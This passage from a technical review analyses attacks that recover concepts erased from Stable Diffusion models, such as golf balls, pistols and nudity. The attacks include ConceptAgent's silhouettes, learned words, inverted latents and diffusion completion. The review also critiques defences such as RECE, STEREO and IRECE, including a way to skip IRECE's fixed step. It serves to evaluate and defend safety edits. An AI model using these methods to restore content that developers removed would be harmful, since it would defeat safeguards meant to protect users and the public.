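For three of the concepts, the attack's recognition rate stayed below the original model's on every erased model. The exception is the pistol under UCE, which the classifier recognised more often after erasure and attack than in the original model's images. ConceptAgent generates the object alone, cuts it out, pastes it into a scene and ranks the results. These steps should all help a classifier recognise the object, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the erased model draws pistols better. ImageNet also has no class called "pistol" (the nearest is "revolver"), so the rate depends on which labels Sun and colleagues accepted.

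The golf-ball results are more convincing than they would be with a less specific classifier, because ImageNet has a separate class for ping-pong balls that could fit a plain white ball. Still, the attack deliberately builds a look-alike, and a white ball on short grass could be enough to get the label "golf ball". Running the pipeline with "ping-pong ball" as the goal and counting how often the classifier still outputs "golf ball" would be a simple way to check this.

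#### Different language models

Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with Google's Gemini 3.0 and with Qwen-7B, a much smaller model. The table gives the average over the four concepts.

| Language model | UCE | RECE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 76.0% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Qwen-7B did worse than the other two on UCE but slightly better than GPT-5 on RECE and SPEED. With 200 images per concept, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 percentage points, so many of the differences for single concepts could be due to chance. Overall, a small model works nearly as well as a large one, which makes the attack easier to carry out. Choosing a round white object to stand in for a golf ball takes little reasoning, and a person with a drawing program might do it just as well. The results also suggest that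 the starting shape and the diffusion model contribute more than the language model's reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also ran ConceptAgent on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with all three language models, and report in a chart that it recovered the concepts. They conclude that the attack transfers across diffusion models without adaptation, but two U-Net models from the same family are weak evidence for that. A transformer such as PixArt or a flow-matching model would be a better test. For nudity and blood, Sun and colleagues show example images but give no success rates.

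#### Errors in the baselines

The rates without the attack shouldn't depend on the language model, because they're measured without one. But for pistols under UCE, the paper reports a rate of 20.0% alongside the GPT-5 and Gemini results and 1.0% alongside the Qwen results. The average changes with it, from 5.3% to 0.5%.

The CLIP score for those images is 18.98 in all three places, which is more consistent with the 1.0% figure. The original model's pistol images score about 30, and images without the concept generally score about 18 or 19, so the average should have been about 21 if a fifth of the UCE images had shown a pistol. The SPEED figure for golf balls is doubtful for the same reason. A 31% success rate should give a CLIP score of about 23, but the reported score is 18.89, hardly above UCE's 18.33. Either the classifier detected golf balls in images that had none, or one of the numbers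 is wrong.

The table also has a few smaller errors. Without the attack, RECE's CLIP scores differ from UCE's in the GPT-5 results but match them for every concept in the other two sets, which looks like a copying error. One rate is given as 85.6%, which is impossible with 200 images. These errors don't undermine the main result, because the gap between attacked and unattacked models is far larger than any of them, but they do mean that small differences in the table are not very reliable.

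### Three similar erasures

UCE, RECE and SPEED all solve for new weights in closed form, and all change only the matrices that take the text embeddings as input, although Sun and colleagues say they cover distinct erasure paradigms. The three methods leave the rest of the U-Net unchanged, including the self-attention layers, which makes them nearly ideal targets for an attack that supplies information through the image.

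RECE begins with a UCE edit and then looks for what it missed. As Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain, a different vector can still get the old output from the edited matrices. With e for the erased concept's embedding, RECE finds the vector v that minimises

Σ ‖W_new·v − W_old·e‖² + λ · ‖v‖²

where the sum runs over the edited matrices. The second term keeps v small, because erasing a large vector does more damage to unrelated concepts. RECE erases v in the same way as the original word and can repeat the process. It takes 3.4 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 1.2 for UCE and about an hour for ESD. Both RECE and UCE change 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters.

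RECE includes a defence against attacks, which Gong and colleagues describe as adversarial learning. On nudity, Ring-A-Bell's success rate was 13.4% against RECE, compared with 33.1% against UCE. UnlearnDiffAtk's was still 65.5%, compared with 79.6% against UCE. But RECE searches for attacks in the form of text embeddings, and its extra rounds of erasure seem to offer little protection against a starting image. With GPT-5, ConceptAgent's average against RECE was 74.8%, lower than against UCE, but with Qwen-7B it was slightly higher than against UCE.

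Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, address the harm that erasure does to other concepts. UCE weighs erasing against keeping, so its edit always changes the kept concepts a little, and the changes add up when a developer erases many concepts. SPEED permits only changes that leave the kept concepts exactly alone. With d for the destination concept and k for a kept one, it looks for a change Δ that minimises

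‖(W + ΔP)·e − W·d‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

where the matrix P removes every direction that would affect a kept concept, so that ΔP·k = 0. This is called a null-space constraint. Li and colleagues report that SPEED can erase 100 concepts in five seconds.

SPEED maps an erased concept to a broader one of the same kind, such as Snoopy to "dog". This may explain why the classifier still labelled 45.0% of the SPEED images as tench before any attack. If tench was mapped to "fish", the model would have drawn fish, and the classifier could have labelled some of them as tench. The rise from 45.0% to 67.5% for tench under SPEED would then be much weaker evidence of recovery than the rise from 0.0% to 79.0% under UCE.

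Other erasures would probably resist this attack better. In the diffusion-completion tests by Lu and colleagues, the UCE model finished a partly drawn object much more often than the ESD-u and gradient-ascent models did. ConceptAgent gives the erased model a later but much cruder start, and the three models would probably rank similarly against it.

Sun and colleagues did not test any methods that use adversarial training, such as STEREO, AdvUnlearn or Huang and colleagues' Receler. These methods train against text inputs too, so we can't assume they would stop a coloured disc. TINA+ got past STEREO through the starting latent, but that latent can hold nearly the whole picture, while a disc under heavy noise holds very little. We would learn far more about ConceptAgent by testing it on STEREO than on another closed-form edit.

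### Selection, sampler and prompt

Ranking the candidates may raise the success rates, by an amount that depends on how many the Referee keeps. The definition allows any number, and Sun and colleagues mention keeping one. If each test image was the best of 300 candidates, even a very low success rate per candidate would be enough to produce a high reported rate. An attempt that works 0.5% of the time has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent tries. This is very close to the golf-ball result under UCE, where plain prompts worked 0.5% of the time and the attack worked 79.5% of the time.

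This doesn't show that selection explains the result. The 0.5% is a single image out of 200, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The SPEED results also count against that explanation. Plain prompts produced a tench in 45% of those images, so the best of 300 should nearly always have been a tench, but the attack reached only 67.5%. The Referee judges realism as well as content and may have chosen images that the classifier rejected, or the selection may have been much less strict than one in 300.

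If one set of 300 candidates instead supplied all 200 test images, the Referee would have discarded only the worst third. Even if every discarded candidate had failed, the success rate before selection for UCE with GPT-5 would still have been 56%, far above 5.3%. Sun and colleagues could settle this by reporting the rate over all candidates, or by giving the same Referee 300 images from plain prompts.

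The sampler could also contribute to the recovery. ConceptAgent adds fresh noise at every step, and Lu and colleagues found that adding such noise alone recovered some objects from the UCE model they tested. If the baseline used deterministic sampling, recovery caused by the noise would be credited to ConceptAgent. A fair baseline would run a plain prompt through the same random sampler.

The prompts are a larger source of uncertainty. A round white patch under heavy noise could become a golf ball, an egg or the moon, so something else has to determine which one the model generates. The erased name gives a UCE model little or no guidance, but describing the object in other words may still work because the edit covers only particular words. BEAP recovered golf balls from a Receler model by rewriting only the prompt.

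The prompt probably still has a strong effect at step 70, since Sammani and colleagues could add accessories to Stable Diffusion XL images by changing the prompt at much later steps. Running the same prompts from pure noise would show how much they achieve without the silhouettes, and running the silhouettes with an empty prompt would show how much the shapes achieve alone. The main experiments don't separate these effects, so they support the claim that shape and prompt together recover the concept, but not that the starting shape is mainly responsible.

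### The comparison with other attacks

Sun and colleagues compare ConceptAgent with only two other attacks, Concept Inversion and ARC (probably the concept arithmetic of Petsiuk and Saenko, although the citation suggests otherwise). The comparison covers all four concepts but only the UCE models. The results appear in charts, one showing each attack's gain over the erased model and its loss relative to the original, and another showing the accuracy and CLIP scores. They describe ConceptAgent's scores as "competitive or superior", so it apparently didn't outperform the other two attacks in every comparison.

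*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports its own tests of Concept Inversion on UCE models for three of the four concepts, also with a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Concept | Concept Inversion: before | Concept Inversion: after | ConceptAgent (GPT-5): before | ConceptAgent (GPT-5): after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 0.2% | 18.6% | 0.5% | 79.5% |
| Tench | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
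| Garbage truck | 16.4% | 89.6% | 0.5% | 78.0% |

ConceptAgent did about four times as well as Concept Inversion on golf balls and tench and somewhat worse on garbage trucks. The two studies used separate copies of the erased models, and in the last case the copies clearly differed, since one still produced garbage trucks in 16.4% of images before any attack. Concept Inversion also had no step for discarding bad images. Even so, the gap for golf balls and tench is large, possibly because Concept Inversion's learned word acts through the matrices that UCE edited, while ConceptAgent's disc in the latent doesn't pass through them.

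Concept Inversion learns a vector from a few reference pictures and leaves the model's weights frozen. Sun and colleagues' description of it as targeted fine-tuning that inserts a few examples of the concept is therefore misleading, and "few-shot adaptation" is closer. They also say that its images tend to copy those examples, which is a fair question to raise. But when Pham and colleagues placed the learned words in prompts for new scenes, the erased models did about as well by CLIP score as the original Stable Diffusion. This test measures whether the object can appear in other settings more than how varied the object itself is.

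The comparison leaves out LURE, an earlier method by Sun and colleagues. LURE retrains the erased model so that the text and the picture match again, and checks during sampling that the result stays close to the restored concept. It needs the model's weights, so it isn't directly comparable, but including it would have shown how much an attacker loses by working without them. Ring-A-Bell would have been a closer match in the access it requires.

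### What the attacker has to control

Sun and colleagues call ConceptAgent black-box because it never uses the erased model's weights, gradients or internal activations. But the attacker needs more than a text box, because they have to upload a starting image and have the model add noise to it and denoise it. Image-to-image access, the second level in the table of access levels, is enough if the service also lets the user choose roughly how much noise to add. Many image-editing tools have this setting, often called "strength". The attacker can do the cutting, pasting and ranking on another computer.

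This kind of access is realistic. Weng and colleagues point out that erasure research has concentrated on text prompts, although image editing and personalised generation accept other inputs. A service that checked uploads for the erased concept would find only a white disc. It could still check the finished pictures, and it might notice the hundreds of requests needed to produce a full set of candidates.

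Sun and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics card with openly available versions of Stable Diffusion. These therefore show that the attack doesn't need the model's weights, but not that it works on a hosted service, which may fix the noise level, rewrite prompts or filter its output. Someone who has downloaded the model doesn't face these limits, but can also retrain it.

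## Studies that run several attacks on the same erased models

ConceptAgent recovered golf balls from a UCE model about four times as often as Concept Inversion did, but the two papers attacked separately edited models. Most comparisons between attacks have this weakness, and results for textual inversion show how much it can matter. Three studies ran textual inversion on UCE models with full access to the weights, and their recovery rates span 31 percentage points even though the attack and the erasure method were nominally the same. Pham and colleagues recovered the erased objects in 59.4% of images, Lu and colleagues in 71.2% and Weng and colleagues in 90.4%.

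Several choices could explain the gap. Lu and colleagues learned each word from 100 pictures over 3,000 optimisation steps, while Weng and colleagues used one picture and 1,500 steps. The two studies also used different concepts and judges. Copies of an erased model can also differ in how strongly the developer erased the concept. Lu and colleagues trained their ESD models for 200 steps, whereas the original ESD paper used 1,000.

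Random seeds probably have the least effect on results averaged over many prompts, while the number of attempts can matter far more. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) repeats its tests on unsafe content with five seeds and reports standard deviations below 3% for every method and measure.

Running several attacks on the same erased models and scoring them with the same judge removes most of these differences. Lu et al. and Weng et al. both did this, although the attacks in Lu et al. still had unequal numbers of attempts.

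### Seven erasure methods under the same attacks

Lu and colleagues used each of seven methods to erase 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4: ten objects, including golf balls, churches and tench, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier ranked the erased object first. It covers only the objects, because the study scored styles with CLIP. In the completion column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps. The last column shows how often the same models drew unerased concepts recognisably.

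| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Diffusion completion | Noise-based probe | Unerased concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
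| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The table leaves out the inpainting probe, because its classifier judged pictures that were mostly visible from the start.

Every attack in the table comes first on at least one model. Textual inversion leads on UCE, RECE and ESD-x; diffusion completion leads on ESD-u and STEREO; and UnlearnDiffAtk leads on gradient ascent. The noise-based probe leads on Task Vector, but only by 0.7 points, and UnlearnDiffAtk's rate there has a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

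Lu and colleagues consider textual inversion the strongest test overall. It has the highest average across the seven erasure methods, at 34%, and diffusion completion is just behind at 33%. But that order depends on which erasure methods they chose. Three of them (UCE, RECE and ESD-x) edit only the cross-attention layers, and a learned vector can often still make the resulting models produce the old output. On the other four models, textual inversion averages 11% and diffusion completion 17%.

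RECE defends against some text attacks much better than others. Compared with UCE, its extra rounds of erasure reduce UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by almost three quarters, but textual inversion's by less than a fifth. UnlearnDiffAtk has to build its input from existing tokens, so it has far fewer alternatives left than textual inversion, which can use any vector.

The noise-based probe uses no gradients, but it did better than UnlearnDiffAtk on four of the seven models. Lu and colleagues also show an image of a church that the probe recovered with the same prompt and seed on which both text attacks had failed. It is unclear how often such cases occur. Counting the prompts on which at least one attack succeeds would show how much each attack adds to the others.

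#### Damage to other concepts

The erased models that resist attacks best are also the worst at generating unerased concepts. The original model drew recognisable objects in 78.0% of images, compared with about 52% for unerased concepts in the models erased with STEREO and gradient ascent. Attacks on these two models therefore have low recovery rates partly because erasure damaged the models' general ability to generate images.

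Dividing each recovery rate by the same model's rate on unerased concepts roughly corrects for general damage to the model. Diffusion completion then reaches 83% of the unerased rate for UCE and 40% for STEREO, so STEREO looks less robust than its raw recovery rate of 21.2% suggests. For gradient ascent, even the best attack reaches only 12%, so general damage can't be the main reason that models erased this way resist recovery.

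#### The judge

The classifier and the CLIP score again rank the two attacks differently. On STEREO, textual inversion produced recognisable objects more often than UnlearnDiffAtk (6.3% against 3.7%) but had a lower CLIP score (24.5 against 26.1).

The classifier is also described inconsistently, as an ImageNet classifier in the main text but as one trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset, in the appendix. A ten-class classifier has to give every picture one of ten labels, so it would find the erased object by chance in about a tenth of unrelated pictures. The rates under plain prompts are much lower than that, and the ten objects include airliners, which Imagenette has no class for. Both facts suggest that Lu and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

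#### Two types of erasure

Lu and colleagues use the results to sort erasure methods into two types. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the concept, while destruction-based removal makes the model less likely to generate the concept under any input. UCE and both versions of ESD seem to belong to the first type, and gradient ascent to the second.

For further evidence, Lu and colleagues gradually strengthened each erasure and tracked the CLIP embeddings of the images, using 25 images per concept. Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one substitute. Under ESD, the images became more varied and moved little further once the erasure was strong. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division isn't absolute, since Task Vector and STEREO resist learned words but are vulnerable to some of the visual probes.

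#### The classifier-guided probe

In the final paper, Lu and colleagues add a probe that steers sampling with the gradient of a small concept classifier. The attacker therefore has to control the latents but does not need the erased model's gradients.

An online summary of Lu and colleagues' final paper repeats the earlier figures for the other probes and gives these rates for the new one.

| Erasure method | Classifier guidance | Classifier guidance with added noise |
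|---|---|---|
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task Vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

If these figures are right, the combined probe beats textual inversion on UCE and ESD-x, and on Task Vector it does three times as well as any attack in the first table. The classifier learned from pictures of the concept, so it might add the concept to the latent by itself. The gradient-ascent result is evidence against this, because the same guidance produced almost nothing there, although a damaged model might also fail to produce the concept even with good guidance.

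### Unequal numbers of attempts

The attacks in these tables did not all have the same chance to succeed. For the noise-based probe, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt and let CLIP choose one. UnlearnDiffAtk had 40 samples per experiment, each with 40 optimisation steps, and the appendix gives no rule for turning the samples into a single result. The summary of the final paper mentions 24 guidance strengths for the new probe. The paper describes no selection for textual inversion or diffusion completion. The noise-based probe beat UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD-x by 30.7% to 21.0%, but the two attacks also had different budgets.

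No formula can correct for this selection, because its effect depends on how the successes are spread over the prompts. Two attacks might each succeed in 10% of single images. If the first has a 10% chance on every prompt, and its attempts are independent, at least one of 24 images will show the concept for 92% of prompts. If the second always works on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, its rate stays at 10% however many images the attacker generates.

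Counting a prompt as a success if any of several images succeeds can reverse the ranking of two attacks. For example, one attack might always work on 30% of prompts and never on the others, while another has an independent 10% chance of working on each try for every prompt. The first has the higher success rate with one image per prompt, 30% to 10%, but with 24 tries it stays at 30% while the second reaches 92%.

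A fair comparison would report both the single-image rate and the best-of-24 rate. A developer who wants to know how often an ordinary request will bring the concept back needs the single-image rate. The best-of-24 rate better describes the threat from a persistent attacker who can recognise a success and discard the failures.

CLIP selected the noise-based probe's images, and a separate classifier judged them. If that classifier had also selected the images, the rate would have been at least as high, and possibly much higher.

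### Text, learned words and latents in M-ErasureBench

M-ErasureBench (Weng et al., WACV 2026) tests fewer erasure methods but compares different kinds of input and levels of access. It uses ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten broad classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. For each class, Weng and colleagues generated 150 reference pictures with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, using five short prompts and 30 seeds.

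They then attacked the erased models in several ways. Ring-A-Bell turned the short prompts into adversarial ones. Textual inversion learned a word from each reference picture, and DDIM inversion converted each picture into a noisy latent. They prepared the words and latents once with the erased model and once with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a stand-in. The table shows how often a detector found the erased object in the generated images. The rate for the original model was 96.1%. The latent results are for an empty prompt.

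| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Adversarial prompt | Learned word, erased model | Learned word, stand-in | Inverted latent, erased model | Inverted latent, stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% | 91.1% | 41.2% | 92.9% | 57.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% | 90.4% | 35.7% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% | 56.0% | 12.4% | 94.4% | 79.0% |

The learned word is much less effective without access to the erased model's weights. Its recovery rate falls by 50 points for ESD, 55 for UCE and 44 for Receler, and on Receler the transferred word does slightly worse than typing the concept's name. For inverted latents, the rate falls by 36 points for ESD and 15 for Receler, and does not fall for UCE.

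#### A cheap way to improve transfer

Weng and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding random noise of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, presumably out of the usual 255, to the reference pictures before learning each word. The new words learned on the stand-in reached 74.0% on ESD and 54.2% on UCE, but only 15.1% on Receler.

They suggest that the noise makes the meaning of the learned word drift. If so, noisy pictures may have some of the same effect as Han and colleagues' repeated retraining of the stand-in, while requiring almost no extra computation. No study has compared the two methods directly.

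#### Why UCE gives way to any latent

UCE changes only how the model processes text, so the UCE model should behave almost exactly like the original when the prompt is empty. A latent from the original model will therefore work about as well on the UCE model as one computed on the UCE model itself. The 95% is little evidence that the attack discovered a weakness, because the erasure was hardly active in this test.

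When the prompt names the concept, access to the erased model matters a great deal. UCE's rate is then 91.2% with latents from the erased model, but 34.7% with latents from the stand-in. The concept's name probably had its original effect during inversion on the stand-in but a different one during generation on the UCE model, so the two processes did not match.

Other prompts also reduced the rates. With latents from the erased model, the word "image" gave 71% to 77% across the three methods, and "object" gave 48% to 57%. Part of this drop may come from guidance rather than erasure, because Weng and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5, which amplifies the effect of any non-empty prompt and pulls the picture away from the reference. The benchmark did not run the same prompts on the original model, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from guidance.

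It also lacks the untrained-network control that Xiang and colleagues later used for TINA+. The rates of 93% to 95% with the erased model's latents are close to the 96.1% of original images in which the detector found the object. They may mean little more than that the images were preserved when converted to latents and back.

The results of a further test, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the stand-in, are hard to explain. The mismatch between versions ought to make the latents less accurate, yet the rate rose from 57.3% to 89.9% for ESD and from 79.0% to 90.5% for Receler. Weng and colleagues argue that the mismatch moves the latents outside the region where the erased model learned to suppress the concept. They also say that the rates are consistently higher than with the matching stand-in, but UCE's fell from 95.2% to 78.1%. UCE is nearly the original model under an empty prompt, so that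 fall is probably a fair estimate of how much the mismatch lowers the rate. The increases for ESD and Receler need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

#### Receler's uneven protection

On average, adversarial prompts did no better than plain prompts against Receler, which trains against attacks of this type. But the average of 14.8% combines very different classes, and the eight classes other than automobiles and ships average about 4%. Cats, deer and horses never came back, while automobiles rose from 50.7% under plain prompts to 78.9% under adversarial ones. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles vary too much in appearance for an erasure to cover them all.

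Learned words had equally uneven results on Receler. When learned with access to the weights, they raised the rate for dogs from 2.0% to 92.0%, but for birds only from 2.7% to 18.0%. Testing only dogs or only birds would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the attack.

### Agreement between the two studies

Both studies attacked UCE and ESD models, and in both, a word learned with access to the weights worked much better than a search for an adversarial prompt. Their results differ on which erasure method is weaker against such prompts. In M-ErasureBench, Ring-A-Bell brought the concept back far more often on ESD than on UCE. Lu and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk and found a higher rate for UCE. Ring-A-Bell works only with the text encoder, while UnlearnDiffAtk optimises against the erased model itself, so resistance to adversarial prompts may not be a single property that one test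 can measure.

The agreement is clearer for methods that use adversarial training. STEREO kept both text attacks below 7%, but its rate under diffusion completion rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model ran ten steps instead of five. Receler stopped most adversarial prompts and transferred words, but reproduced the object from 79.0% of the latents from the stand-in. These defences are trained to resist certain text inputs, which an attacker who supplies a partly formed picture doesn't need.

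Models erased with gradient ascent can also resist attacks that supply a partly formed image, at least those that Lu and colleagues tried, but everything else they generate gets much worse. Neither study covers the other's most robust methods, so it would be useful to test Receler against diffusion completion and gradient ascent against latent inversion.

The attacks also differ in how much information about the concept they give the erased model. Inverted latents and diffusion completion supply much more than a learned word does, and the noise-based probe supplies none except by using CLIP to select an image. In both studies, attacks that supply more information tend to score higher, so a ranking by success rate partly reflects how much help the erased model received.

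### The IRECE defence

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence against inverted latents, called IRECE. It runs during generation and requires no retraining. At one chosen step, it uses cross-attention to find the parts of the latent that match the erased concept's name, and replaces them with fresh noise:

new z(t) = (1 − M) · z(t) + M · fresh noise

The mask M is 1 where the attention to the name reaches a threshold of 0.4, and 0 elsewhere. The erased model then finishes the picture as usual. In the main description, the attention maps come from the original model, which still links the name to the object.

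They intervene at step 781 of Stable Diffusion's 1,000. In the model's noise schedule, the picture has a weight of about 0.21 at that step and the noise 0.98. A patch of pure noise therefore differs little from the latent around it, which may explain why the example pictures show few visible seams. Intervening earlier in generation disturbed the composition, while intervening later left parts of the object or visible seams.

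With an empty prompt and latents from the erased model, IRECE reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 40%, but the smallest of these three reductions is about 40 percentage points. The reduced rates are all well above those for plain prompts.

UCE probably benefits least because its model, given an empty prompt, can still generate the erased object in the gap if the rest of the scene suggests it. The results by class give some support to this. On the UCE model, IRECE reduced the rate from 95.3% to 26.7% for trucks, but only from 98.0% to 82.0% for automobiles.

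The tests of IRECE cover only latent inversion, so its effect on adversarial prompts and learned words is unknown. It also protects a hosted service better than a downloaded model, because anyone who runs the sampling loop can leave it out. Even on a hosted service, a user with image-to-image access can bypass the fixed intervention at step 781 by starting generation partway through, for example at step 700. ConceptAgent's coloured silhouettes seem to enter at about that level, so IRECE with these settings would probably miss them.

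## Whether recovery shows that the model kept the concept

When an attack makes an erased model generate a golf ball, the ball may come from the model's weights, from something the attacker supplied, or from both. Most papers on recovery conclude that erased models retain the concept and that erasure only suppresses it. Three of them offer formal arguments as well as experiments, but these arguments either assume that the model kept the concept or would apply to almost any network. The experiments are better evidence, though few include a model that never learned the concept.

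### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

Lu and colleagues point out that an erased model's ordinary output is hard to interpret, because a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. If the erased model responds to "golf ball" with a picture of a lawn, it may have lost the concept, which they call destruction, or it may still have the concept and steer away from it, which they call avoidance.

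This would explain why gradient ascent tended to settle on one substitute while ESD gave more varied pictures. Under destruction, the prompt still steers the model towards golf balls, but golf balls have become unlikely, so the model draws a similar object that is still likely. Under avoidance, the prompt steers the model differently, and the pictures look more like those it draws with no prompt. Lu and colleagues concede that a consistent substitute does not always indicate destruction, because avoidance may also produce one.

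Their idea of destruction requires both that the model rarely generates the concept and that it retains no knowledge of it, though the first can be true without the second. Gradient ascent meets the first condition in their tests, but probably not the second. They used 60 fine-tuning steps for most concepts and only 10 for English springers and garbage trucks, and ten small steps are unlikely to have removed everything the network had learned about a dog breed. A network that predicts badly only for springers must still detect springers somehow, either from the prompt or from the picture.

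### Added noise and a positive probability

Lu and colleagues support their noise-based probe with a proof sketch. They claim that if the sampler adds fresh noise, the probability that the finished picture shows the erased concept is greater than zero. The argument has three steps:

1. Deterministic sampling never enters the region of latents that belong to pictures of the concept.
2. Fresh noise turns the path into a random one. A theorem that Stroock and Varadhan published in 1972, about which paths a random process can follow, then implies that the path can reach this region.
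3. In some parts of the region, the erased network's predictions still contain a weak signal of the concept, so the remaining steps may complete the picture.

The third step is an assumption, called partial latent retention, that the model kept the concept. The sketch therefore can't be evidence that it did.

The conclusion follows without that premise. A step that adds Gaussian noise can produce any latent, so every region of latent space with nonzero volume has a positive probability. The latents that decode to golf balls fill such a region, since a tiny change to one of them leaves the ball recognisable. Samplers often add no noise in the last step, but that step changes the latent only slightly, so the same reasoning applies one step earlier. Even a network trained only on cats, or an untrained one, would therefore have a positive probability of generating a golf ball.

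Saying that a probability is above zero is a very weak claim in a space this large. For example, the probability that random noise matches a given pattern of plus and minus signs across a latent's 16,384 numbers is above zero, but it is only about 1 in 10^4,932.

The first step is also doubtful, because the starting noise can take any value even when the rest of the sampling is deterministic. If the network is reasonably smooth, the continuous-time sampler in the sketch connects every finished latent to some starting latent, so deterministic sampling also has a positive probability of generating the concept. Latent inversion searches for the starting latents that produce it.

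The measured rates are much better evidence than the proof. A network with no information about golf balls or church towers would almost never generate them from noise, so the probe's 27.7% rate on ESD-u models is good evidence that ESD leaves much of the concept in place, even though CLIP selected the best images.

### ConceptAgent's two theorems

In *Whispers in the Noise*, Sun and colleagues state two theorems to explain why a coloured silhouette can bring a concept back, but they do not prove either in the main text.

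#### The switch from text to latent

In the first theorem, the guided prediction is the sum of a text term, w · [ε(z, t, c) − ε(z, t, ∅)], and the prediction for an empty prompt, ε(z, t, ∅). According to the theorem, there is a switching step t*. Below t*, the prompt determines the content if the text term is the longer vector. Above t*, the latent determines the content if the empty-prompt prediction is longer.

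The theorem in that paper has the direction of time backwards. In the paper, t is highest for pure noise and falls to 0 as the picture forms, so "above t*" means early in generation. Under the theorem, the latent therefore controls generation first and the prompt controls it afterwards, but the rest of the paper argues the opposite. This is probably a slip, and swapping the two inequalities would correct it.

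The comparison of lengths is a more serious problem. Putting the formula for the clean guess into the text term gives

text term = −w · √[a(t) / (1 − a(t))] · [clean guess with prompt − clean guess without]

At the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion's schedule, the square root is about 0.07, so with the common guidance scale of 7.5, the text term is about half as long as the difference between the two clean guesses. Xiang and colleagues note that clean latents have less energy than random noise. If the two guesses differed as much as two unrelated finished pictures do, their difference would therefore be at most about 1.4 per number, and the text term at most about 0.7. The empty-prompt prediction closely resembles random noise, so its typical size is about 1.

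So at the start of generation, where the prompt is supposed to dominate, the text term is shorter than the empty-prompt prediction. The prompt may still have influence there. The empty-prompt prediction is long because the latent is full of noise, whether or not it also contains content, so its length is a poor measure of what controls the picture.

#### Trajectories that meet

The second theorem assumes that the function that turns each latent into the next is Lipschitz and non-injective. Lipschitz means that the function can increase the distance between two latents by at most a fixed factor, and non-injective means that two different latents can lead to the same next latent. The theorem concludes that two trajectories with different meanings become indistinguishable at some step and that both then end in the erased concept.

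This conclusion doesn't follow. A model that turns every latent into the same grey latent satisfies both premises, and all its trajectories meet, but it never draws a golf ball. Even in a better model, the two trajectories that merge might both lead to a cat. The conclusion also requires the erased model to have a "golf ball" outcome that the trajectories can reach, which again assumes that the model kept the concept.

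The approximate form of the claim is no better supported. A Lipschitz function limits how fast two nearby latents can separate, but they can still end up far apart. If each step can increase the gap by 10%, the gap could become 790 times as large over 70 steps. ConceptAgent's sampler also adds fresh noise at every step, so two runs from the same latent can give different pictures.

The premise that latents merge needs support too. With a smooth network and small enough steps, a deterministic sampler never merges two latents.

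Above all, the theorem implies only that some pair of trajectories meets, whereas an attacker needs to know whether the trajectory from a particular white disc meets one that leads to a golf ball. A rough calculation suggests that it doesn't, at least in a strict sense. Suppose the latents of the disc and the ball differ by half a unit in each of the 3,200 numbers that the disc covers. After noising to step 70, the two would still be about 8.5 standard deviations apart, so an ideal detector could easily distinguish them.

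Recovery only requires the network to denoise a noisy disc, under a suitable prompt, much as it would denoise a noisy golf ball. The two don't have to be indistinguishable. Whether a particular erased model does this has to be tested, and ConceptAgent's results are direct evidence that three such models often do.

### Switching between the original and the erased model

Sun and colleagues tested switching between the original and erased models during generation. The concept survived when the original model ran the early steps, but not when the erased model did. It also stayed suppressed when the erased model ran the early steps with limited text guidance. They conclude that erasure leaves the later steps largely intact.

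The paper doesn't give the switching point or, in the first case, name the model that ran the late steps. If the original model ran them, the erased model played no part in the result. If the erased model ran them, the result resembles diffusion completion, where the outcome depended heavily on the erasure method. "Largely intact" may therefore describe the closed-form edits that Sun and colleagues studied, but it doesn't describe every erasure.

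In the second case, the original model certainly has the concept, yet it couldn't draw it after the erased model had set the layout. A model can therefore fail to produce a concept it has, so a failed attack is weak evidence that erasure destroyed the concept.

The second case is not specific to erasure either. If the early steps had drawn a lawn for any other reason, that might also have kept the golf ball from appearing. A simple control would use the original model for every step, with a prompt for a lawn in the early steps and for a golf ball in the late ones. If the ball failed to appear in the control too, the test would show only that early steps determine the content of a picture.

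### LURE and the implicit function theorem

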